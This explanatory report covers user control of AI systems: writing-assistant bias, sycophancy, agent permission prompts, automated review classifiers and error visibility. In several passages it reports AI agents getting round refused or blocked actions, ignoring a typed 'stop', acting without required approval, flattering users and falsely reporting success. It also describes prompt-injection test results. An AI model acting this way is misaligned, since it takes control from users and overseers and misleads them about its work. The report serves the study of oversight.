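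The programmers accepted 34% of suggestions, but acceptance was a poor sign of approval. Sometimes they accepted code to read it with syntax highlighting, or to see what Copilot would suggest next, and planned to check it later. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. The average checking time for the deferred suggestions was 3.25 seconds counting only the time before acceptance, and 15.21 seconds including the later checking. Mozannar and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how many accepted suggestions are still in the code after, say, ten minutes.

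### Suggestions that change the writer's opinion

Jakesch and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether the model can also influence the user. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences for a mock Reddit discussion on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. Everyone else saw suggestions in grey text whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word, ask for a new one or keep typing. For half of these people, the researchers set up the model to suggest text in favour of social media, and for the other half, text against it.

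The researchers steered the model with a prompt that participants couldn't see. Before each request, the software put an instruction to explain why social media is good (or bad) in front of the participant's text. The model still followed any participant who argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. After that, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

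People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Part of this effect came from paid participants pressing the tab key to accept suggestions and finish sooner. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average difference from the control group was 0.38 among those who spent less than 160 seconds writing and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and about a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions.

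Participants' own opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant agreed that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The shift was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction. Even among participants who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% recognised that its suggestions were one-sided.

The researchers deliberately used a strong bias and a topic on which many people have no firm view, and they measured opinions only minutes later. A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, partly addresses the doubt about the choice of topic. Its two preregistered experiments had 2,582 participants and covered topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.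 Participants who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale. The shift also appeared among those who accepted none of the suggestions.

The same arguments had less effect when participants read them as a fixed text, so some of the influence seems to come from participants building the arguments into their own writing. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that the team had warned people before and after the task and "nothing helped".

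These participants had about as much control over the text as an interface can give, since they could reject every word. But a user reads a suggestion before rejecting it, and by then she has already thought about its point. Naaman told Science News that, as a precaution, he writes down his thoughts before turning to AI for help.

### What chat adds and what it hides

With chat, the shop owner doesn't have to set up a document. If the program she gets is too complicated, she can ask for a simpler one without repeating her request. She can also ask why a line is there, which she can't do with an inline suggestion.

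In return, the shop owner gives up some of the settings. Consumer chat products generally choose the temperature themselves and offer a button for generating another reply, which draws one more candidate. The developer also writes a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's first message and normally hidden from her. It may tell the model to keep answers short or avoid certain subjects. If she keeps getting a bare script when she wants a full explanation, she can't tell whether the model has misinterpreted her request or is following such an instruction. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, ranks the developer's instructions above the user's when they conflict.

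The user also doesn't choose the assistant's persona. Instruction tuning shapes the model's manner, including how readily it refuses, apologises or agrees. The user can ask for a different tone, but the model's training and the system prompt may counteract that request.

What the user can see and set depends mostly on the product, not on whether it uses chat. Many developers who build on a chat model can set the temperature and write the system prompt, while the writing assistant in Jakesch's experiment was a completion tool whose users couldn't see the prompt steering it. Chat does differ in that its template always has a place for text from somebody else, whereas in a plain completion box the user writes the whole context.

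### Why prompts are hard to write

Users can write prompts in ordinary language, but some wordings work better than others. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues gave ten people with no expertise in AI a tool for improving a chatbot that talks a user through a recipe. Participants could change the bot's instructions and test the result. Most worked by trial and error. They fixed whatever had just gone wrong, tried the new prompt once or twice and took a single success or failure as proof of what the model could do.

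The participants also treated the model as they would a person, preferring to tell it what to do rather than show it examples, although examples are often the more effective way to steer a language model. The study had ten participants and one kind of task, so it can't show how common these habits are. But expert programmers had similar trouble with Copilot. Two of those Barke and colleagues observed wished for a guide to writing comments that Copilot would understand.

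Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues suggest in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2024) that some of the difficulty arises before the user starts wording a prompt. In addition to the gulfs of execution and evaluation, they describe a gulf of envisioning, the distance between having a goal and having a clear enough intention to write a prompt. A user may not know what the task should be, how to instruct the model to do it or what to expect from the output. The shop owner, for example, wants a tidy list but may not have considered whether to delete the extra entries or merge them. She also has to guess how much detail the model needs, and decide what a good result would look like before she has seen one.

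Menus in older software gave users some help by listing what the program could do, whereas an empty chat box accepts any request, including those the model will handle badly.

Seeing a result can help close this gulf. One programmer in the study by Mozannar and colleagues wanted to find the two most closely related variables in a data set. His first comment asked Copilot for the position of the largest number in a table of correlations, but the suggested code returned the number itself. He rewrote the comment to describe his purpose instead of the procedure, asking for "the two features most correlated", and accepted the next suggestion. He thought of the new wording because he could read the first suggestion and see what was wrong, which the shop owner couldn't do with a program in a language she doesn't know.

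### Requests that arrive over several turns

People who don't yet know exactly what they want tend to start with a vague request and add details as they go. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues found in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) that models did much worse when a request arrived in pieces, even though chat seems suited to working this way.

The study took tasks with complete written instructions, including programming, database queries and mathematics, and split each instruction into short fragments. A simulated user revealed at most one fragment per turn. For comparison, the model received the original instruction all at once in one condition, and all the fragments together as a list in another, to check whether splitting had lost information. Performance with the list stayed at about 95% of the original level. When the fragments came one at a time, average performance across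 15 models and six tasks fell by 39%.

The researchers ran every task many times to separate a model's ability from its reliability. Performance in the better runs fell by only about 15%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, produced a full solution too early, and kept it even when later messages contradicted it.

This fits the way chat works, since a wrong guess in the second turn stays in the document the model uses to write the fifth. When the shop owner corrects a bad program in chat, both the program and her correction remain in the text, whereas in an editor she would delete the bad line and the model would never see it again. Many chat products let a user edit an earlier message, which removes what followed.

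The simulated users in this experiment were simpler than real ones, because they didn't notice when a conversation had gone wrong and start again, as a person might. The models were those available in early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the 39% is best read as a measurement of that generation. Whatever the figure is for newer models, a user whose conversation has gone wrong can easily collect everything she has said into one message and send it in a new chat.

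### Corrections and sycophancy

Users steer a chat model mainly by correcting it, which works only if the model responds to whether the correction is right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested assistants for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In one test, the researchers asked five assistants factual questions, then said they didn't think the answer was right and asked whether the assistant was sure, without giving a reason. The assistants often apologised and abandoned correct answers. The worst, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

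An assistant like this gives the user no check on herself. Suppose that an answer has a probability w of being wrong, and that the model backs down with probability a when it is wrong and b when it is right. If the user objects and the model backs down, the probability that the answer really was wrong is

wa / (wa + (1 − w)b).

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are wrong, and the model backs down from 90% of its wrong answers when a user challenges them. If it also backs down from 10% of its correct answers, its backing down raises the probability that the answer was wrong from 20% to 69%. If it backs down from 90% of its correct answers, the probability stays at 20%. The user has then learned nothing about whether the answer was wrong, though the model's apology probably makes her feel that she has caught a mistake.

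The shop owner may also end up with a worse program. If she misreads a correct one and complains that it deletes one spouse from each couple, she might receive an apology and a "corrected" version that does delete one.

Instruction tuning is a likely cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that the people who compare answers for training tend to prefer ones that match a user's stated views, and sometimes choose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue more broadly that training on human preferences and values can teach a model to validate users when this leads to worse outcomes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because it flattered and agreed with people too much. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term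 feedback from users.

Completion models can also drift towards the writer's opinion. The model in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues did this until the researchers added the second hidden instruction. A text that argues for one side usually goes on arguing for it, so agreement is often the most likely continuation.

Users are often right, so training a model never to back down would not solve the problem. A good assistant would change its answer when the user gives a reason and keep it when the user only expresses doubt. Users can help by hiding their own view, so that the model has no opinion to agree with. For example, they can open a new chat, paste in two versions of a program and ask which one keeps both spouses.

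### Chat as the default interface

Some researchers think the industry settled on chat too quickly. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, argue that chatbots only appear to give their users a lot of control. A user can type anything, but she usually gets a single reply. A search engine would show her a page of sources that may disagree, whereas a chatbot has already chosen what to include, and she can't see what it left out. The chatbot may then offer her several next steps, none of which is to dispute the answer. Disputing it takes skill with prompts and may not change anything. References don't necessarily help, because they can make it seem that somebody has already checked the answer.

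Beyond user control, the paper also discusses emotional dependence, jobs and the water that data centres use. Many of these harms would come with any popular product that runs on large models, whatever its interface. Ghosh and colleagues partly allow for this by sorting harms into those of the model, the interface and the deployment, but they still present chat as what connects them. Some of their evidence points to the model instead. They cite a finding that models from different companies, asked for a metaphor about time, all gave one of the same two answers, so an interface that showed ten candidates instead of one wouldn't have helped much.

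Their criticism of the single reply is stronger because it concerns the interface itself. A chat user can ask for three alternatives or for the case against, but the gulf of envisioning makes her unlikely to ask for an alternative she doesn't know exists. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that chatbots should offer several perspectives or solutions without being asked, at least where a question has more than one reasonable answer.

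The main argument for chat is that more people can use it. Colazzo (2026), in *Beyond the Conversational Paradigm*, notes that a plain text conversation is easier to get started with than a screen full of controls, and so may suit beginners and open-ended tasks better. Ghosh and colleagues, who object to chat becoming the only option, accept that it benefits language learners, some people with disabilities and others who find ordinary software hard to use. People also seem to trust conversational systems more than graphical ones. Colazzo cites a 2022 experiment that found this for a decision-support tool. Whether this trust is an advantage depends on how often the system is right.

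Designers can combine conversation with graphical controls, and some systems already do. Colazzo describes a continuum from pure conversation to interfaces with many graphical controls, and she plans to study which mixture suits which person and task in her doctoral research. DirectGPT, a 2024 research prototype by Masson, Malacria and colleagues, keeps the text, code or picture in view. The user selects the part she wants to change, and the software turns her action into a prompt. In their tests, participants finished editing tasks 50% faster than with ordinary ChatGPT and wrote half as many prompts. DynaVis, by Vaithilingam, Glassman and colleagues, is for editing charts. The user types a request, and the system makes the change and adds a control, such as a slider, so she can adjust the same feature later without typing.

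Commercial products have moved in the same direction. Ghosh and colleagues mention Anthropic's Claude Design, in which the user edits a generated canvas directly, and Google's NotebookLM, which bases its answers on documents the user has uploaded and cites them in the text.

Combining controls such as sliders with written requests makes up for weaknesses in each. A slider shows exactly what can change and by how much, but it covers only the features that somebody, or the model, has provided. A written request can describe anything, but the user can't be sure how the model will interpret it. The shop owner could describe what she counts as a duplicate in her customer list and get back a table of suspected pairs, each with a tick box. She could then untick the married couples before allowing any rows to be deleted.

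## Steering what an agent does with permissions, approvals and interruptions

The shop owner can use a table of suspected duplicates to influence what an agent deletes only if the product pauses to show it to her. Her control over the agent therefore depends on when the deployment is configured to involve her. Products mainly use six controls: plan approval, permission prompts, standing rules, automated review, interruption and rollback.

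Suppose the agent is about to run a database command that keeps the oldest entry for each e-mail address and deletes the other 214. One of the 214 belongs to João Silva, who shares an e-mail address with his wife Maria.

### One deletion under six controls

With plan approval, the agent first lists its intended steps: find the addresses that occur more than once, keep the oldest entry for each, delete the rest and count what is left. The owner can object to the second step in her own words before the agent has changed anything. But after she approves the plan, the agent can still depart from it unless the product checks later commands against it.

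A permission prompt shows the user the command the agent wants to run, such as a line of database code containing "GROUP BY email", and the agent waits for the user to allow or refuse it. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the user can also choose not to be asked again about commands of the same kind.

If she accepts such an offer, she creates a standing rule, which settles a type of action in advance. The usual choices are "allow", "ask" and "never". For deletions, "never" makes the program reject the command, "ask" brings back the permission prompt, and "allow" lets the command run, so that she hears about it only afterwards, if at all.

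To interrupt the agent, she has to follow the trace and press stop in time. The deletion takes less than a second, so she would have to press stop while the agent was still counting addresses.

Rollback returns the data to an earlier state. A backup from that morning would restore João's account, but it would erase any orders customers had placed since then. Rollback also couldn't recall an email telling him that his account was closed.

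In automated review, a second model decides whether the agent's actions can go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one version. Actions that only read or search go ahead at once, as do edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect and reverse later. Most other actions go to a classifier, the model that allows or blocks them. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, it reviews it again, this time reasoning in writing. If the action is still blocked, the agent gets a message telling it to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent has to turn to the user.

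The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent nor a hostile web page could manipulate the classifier into allowing an action. In the shop example, the classifier would receive a request to remove duplicates and a command to delete rows that share an address. Without the rows themselves, it couldn't detect that João and Maria are different people. It might still block the deletion, because the article's examples of actions to block include deleting a batch of shared code branches after a vague request to "clean up old branches".

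### Whether users read the prompts

Of the six controls, permission prompts seem to give the user the most power, because the agent can't act without her consent. But her consent gives her control only if she reads the prompt, can judge the action from it, is asked about the actions that matter, and can make a refusal or a stop take effect. Since all four conditions must hold, if each held for 80% of harmful actions, independently of the others, the prompts would stop only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of them.

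Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show that they have stopped reading them, because a careful user would approve just as many if 97% of the requests were harmless.

To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run, and recorded the tester's answer. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the classifier had allowed, so adding the human check to the classifier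 would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The usual explanation, approval fatigue, is the tendency to stop paying attention after many requests. It can explain this decline, but not why testers refused so few dangerous commands at the start. They may already have been in the habit of clicking "approve" in their own work.

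The testers may also have cared less than they would on their own projects, because they were working in a test environment and would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. A clearly dangerous command is probably easier for a classifier to recognise than an action that goes slightly too far. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases of Claude overstepping its instructions, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The experiment is good evidence that many people click through prompts, but the size of the gap could be quite different for people working on their own projects.

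Developers' own accounts also suggest that many don't review an agent's actions closely before approving them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

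Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code weren't clearly more careful with its requests. Among them, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

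People reported these habits themselves, and the researchers removed careless and fraudulent answers from the original 583 submissions. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without studying it can be sensible. The survey shows how common the habit is, but it doesn't show how many harmful actions got through because of it.

### Whether users can judge the action

Reading an approval prompt helps little if it doesn't show what the action will do. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Richer displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of the file, tend to accompany file edits.

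A short command can hide much of what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The 2026 study examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't told the user enough, with a few reports falling into both groups. The sample contains only cases that ended in damage, so it can't show how often an uninformative prompt leads to harm.

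Users push back much more often when they can see what the agent intends. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans involve decisions that people usually want to make themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and reports that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users can also reject a plan to ask for a better one, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure attention alone. Still, the shop owner is much more likely to notice "keep the oldest entry for each address" in a plan than "GROUP BY email" in a command.

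Users may approve actions that go beyond their requests even when the prompts are plainly worded. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant for a day of e-mail, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Each prompt described the action in everyday language and gave the recipient, the amount or the data involved. Participants who had to decide on every action approved the seven out-of-scope actions 40% of the time.

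Some of these approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. People may approve an action because they misunderstand it or because they have decided it is a good idea, and the count doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

### Asking about the right actions

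A product can also let an important action through without asking. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When they set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", Claude still created an e-mail draft without asking, and said it had inferred permission from their request. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, offered no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail there without asking, although the same action required permission outside agent mode. Michael and Roesner could observe only the products' behaviour, not their internal rules, and such products change often. The researchers worry that a product can appear to give users control even though the product itself determines when to ask.

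Users also turn off many approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. Rules that let any Python program run without approval are also common. A developer may create one to avoid repeatedly approving the same test script, but the rule also allows programs that delete files or send them elsewhere. Claude Code may then ask about less dangerous actions than the ones it runs without asking. It stops applying these broad rules when a user turns on auto mode.

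Catching every risky command would still miss much of what users want to correct. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated, and 51% because it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The shop owner did ask the agent to delete duplicates, and its mistake is in what it counts as a duplicate. Asking about that would protect João better than asking whether the agent may delete rows. Many developers seem to want such questions, since 57% said that an agent should pause when its instructions are ambiguous.

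### What a refusal or a stop does

When the user refuses an action, the program usually passes the refusal to the model and the loop continues. The agent can then look for another way to reach its goal, which is often what the user wants. But agents sometimes treat obstacles as problems to get around. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, from Anthropic's earlier article, a software release failed a safety check, and the agent retried it with an option that skips the check.

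If the owner refuses the deletion, the agent might build a new customer table without the 214 rows and replace the old one with it. She would then see new approval prompts, none containing the word "delete". Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, therefore recommend that products let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired of answering.

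Withdrawing permission can be harder than refusing it. Michael and Roesner gave Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder and found that they couldn't revoke it within the session. A new session started without access, but an old session still had it when reopened. Only six of the 21 research proposals they reviewed clearly allowed users to change or revoke a permission later.

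A stop button can end the agent's loop, but the agent may not obey a typed "stop", just as it may not obey a typed prohibition. Yan mentions an agent that kept deleting a safety researcher's e-mails after she told it to stop.

### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users rely less on permission prompts and more on interruption. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, researchers compared Claude Code users according to how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran the agent on full auto-approve about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But interruptions also became more common. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of the agent's turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. (A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or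 gets interrupted.)

Anthropic concludes that these users now supervise by letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without having to approve every action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

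The figures fit this explanation but don't show that interruption replaces what the prompts provided. A user who approves each action can object by refusing at the prompt, but on auto-approve she has to interrupt. Some of the rise may therefore come from the change of mode alone. People who complete 750 sessions also differ from those who give up after ten. Most importantly, the study can count interruptions but not the mistakes that nobody noticed. A user who interrupts 9% of turns steps in about once every 11 turns. If each turn contains about ten actions, the average per prompt in the later study of 400,000 sessions, that would be roughly one interruption for every 110 actions.

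How closely a user can watch an agent also depends on how long each turn lasts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to follow from beginning to end. But the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will read a trace for that long.

The agent can also involve the user by stopping to ask questions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches. A message asking whether people who share an address count as duplicates would solve the shop owner's problem. But she gets that message only if the model detects that her request is ambiguous, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may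 ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. Whether the agent asks depends more on the model's training than on the product's settings.

### Approval, automated review and user-written rules compared

Yan's experiment had three groups, and Yan analysed answers from 113 participants. In the first group, 34 people approved each action. In the second, 44 people had automated review, in which a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. In the third, 35 people wrote standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

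| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the task blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of actions that went beyond the task. After adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of people who approved each action and 14.5 points below that of people with automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing the rules.

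The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision to them at the moment of action. They then approved two thirds of the actions beyond the task that they were asked about. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked two unwanted actions without interfering with any task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. It was understandable that the others kept the option open, since they couldn't know this in advance.

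The group with automated review shows a similar weakness. The model referred ten actions to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task, so it had picked out every one of them. Participants then approved 46% of the seven. If the model had blocked what it referred, none would have gone through, but the assistant would also have failed to carry out three of the 11 actions that the tasks required. (Claude Code's auto mode blocks first and turns to the user only after repeated refusals, or when the agent itself decides to ask.)

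Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, even though they differed in how much they blocked. Shneiderman and Maes sometimes overlooked this difference between having control and feeling in control in their debate. The difference also makes user satisfaction a poor way to choose between permission systems.

The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among the participants recruited earlier. The four categories were so broad that "ask" may have been the only sensible answer for many people. For example, someone might be willing to write "allow messages to my sister" but not "allow messages".

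### Who should decide

Human approval blocked more unwanted actions than either alternative in Yan's experiment, but only 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's. The conditions were very different. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts in plain language, and more than a third of the actions went beyond the task, which gave them a reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers were busy with a programming task and saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Approval is therefore most likely to work when the prompts are few, readable and about something the user cares about. The user also knows things that no reviewer can find in the request. For example, only the shop owner can say for certain whether she wants one customer record per household or one per person.

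Automated review avoids the problem of fatigue. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier's catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. They may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, and those sessions would then contain more serious harm even if the approval prompts helped.

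How much an automated reviewer adds depends on how well the model resists attacks by itself. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when an automated reviewer checked its actions. Against Anthropic's latest models, 0.09% succeeded without the extra safeguards and none with auto mode. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

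In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had authorised. A request to "clean up" a set of code changes, for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says replacing careful manual approval with auto mode is arguably a step backwards, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would include changes to a shop's only customer database.

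Standing rules, like the restricted database account, have the advantage that ordinary software can enforce them. They work only if users will commit in advance, which most of Yan's participants wouldn't, and if the software recognises which actions a rule covers. Yan also built a program that uses a language model to sort tools into categories. In a simulated test of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked. Michael and Roesner found that none of the 21 proposals fully combined little effort for the user, precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement.

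Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risks to people increase as users hand over more control. They conclude that nobody should develop agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control. The evidence on approval fatigue supports part of this position, because a limit on what an agent can do doesn't depend on users reading every approval prompt.

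The same evidence makes it harder to say which systems keep enough human control. A user who approves every command has little more influence than one who has turned the prompts off, even though an agent that asks each time looks semi-autonomous. Replacing her approvals with a good classifier might reduce the risk, even though she formally hands over more decisions. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that an agent in auto mode still works within constraints set by people, so their objection to full autonomy doesn't apply to it. Claude Code's bypass mode, which drops the permission checks, comes closer to what they oppose. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode.

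## What makes an error visible

A user can refuse, interrupt or reverse only what she notices. Error visibility is the chance that she notices an error while something can still be done about it. If the shop owner learns of a deleted record from an angry customer a month later, and the backups are gone, the error wasn't visible in this sense.

### Four conditions

Some sign of the error must appear in what the product shows the user (S). She must look at it (L), recognise that something is wrong (R), and still have time to act (T). Visibility is the product of four probabilities:

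V = P(S) × P(L | S) × P(R | S, L) × P(T | S, L, R).

The vertical bar means "given", so P(L | S) is the chance that she looks, given that there is something to see. Each factor is conditional on the earlier ones, so the formula holds even when the conditions affect one another. V can't be larger than its smallest factor, so even a very clear display doesn't help someone who never opens it.

Often there is evidence of an error, but no agent or user acts on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, such as a web page that contradicted an agent's belief. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. These percentages are rough because a language model labelled the runs and the researchers did not check its labels against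 human ones. A user who sees only the final message of such a run cannot see this evidence.

An agent can also pass the point of recovery before its error becomes visible. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents on a set of command-line tasks. Half the runs had made the decisive error by step 7, and half were past recovery by about step 12, but not until about step 16 had half shown any outward sign of trouble. "Past recovery" means only that the agent never got back on course. No user was present, and a person could have restarted the task unless the agent had already changed something outside it.

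Transparency is how much a system discloses about its work, and it differs from visibility. It mainly raises the chance that an error is shown, P(S), and can lower the chance that the user looks at it, P(L), since few people will read 200 log entries about a customer list. An explanation helps the user recognise an error if it states the rule that the model applied, but a fluent explanation of a wrong rule may reassure her.

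Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right, describes many answers together. If a perfectly calibrated model is 90% sure of each of ten answers, one will be wrong on average, but its confidence doesn't show which one. The error rate measures how often errors occur, while visibility (V) measures the share of them that the user catches in time. In N tasks with an error rate of e, the user fails to catch N × e × (1 − V) errors in time.

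### How different errors show

Users need to see different things to notice different kinds of error. The table gives an example of each kind from the shop owner's task.

| Error | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken code | The script stops halfway | An error message |
| False statement | The model says that the script keeps the newest entry, but it keeps the oldest | Reading or testing the script |
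| Misread request | The model merges households when she meant individuals | Comparing the result with her intention |
| Omission | The agent cleans one of two customer tables | Remembering the other table and opening it |
| Side effect | The agent renames a column that the newsletter program uses | Checking something she never asked the agent to touch |
| False report of success | The agent reports a test that it didn't run | Running the test or finding the gap in the trace |

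One mistake can belong to several of these kinds. Broken code is usually the easiest to notice because the computer reports an error, while the other kinds can leave everything looking normal.

Agents are better at noticing errors that come with a message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in the tools of six models. When a tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials, compared with 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault, partly because the test environments produced some errors of their own. The experiment didn't test people, but an agent that accepts a wrong value will probably build on it without warning the user.

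Omissions are hard to see because skipped work leaves nothing on the screen. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of test runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

Wang and colleagues describe a side effect of an agent's work in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Someone reading those reports would have learned that the task was stuck but would have had no reason to check the list of user accounts.

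A false report of success hides errors especially well, because the report is often the only thing the user reads. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Not all of these claims hid a failed task, since a report can also misdescribe work that succeeded. Among tasks that do fail, false reports of success can be very common. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a system that operates graphical software reported success in 111 of its 125 failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports false success in 75.8% of failures on a set of tasks with personal apps, counting only agents that explicitly signal completion.

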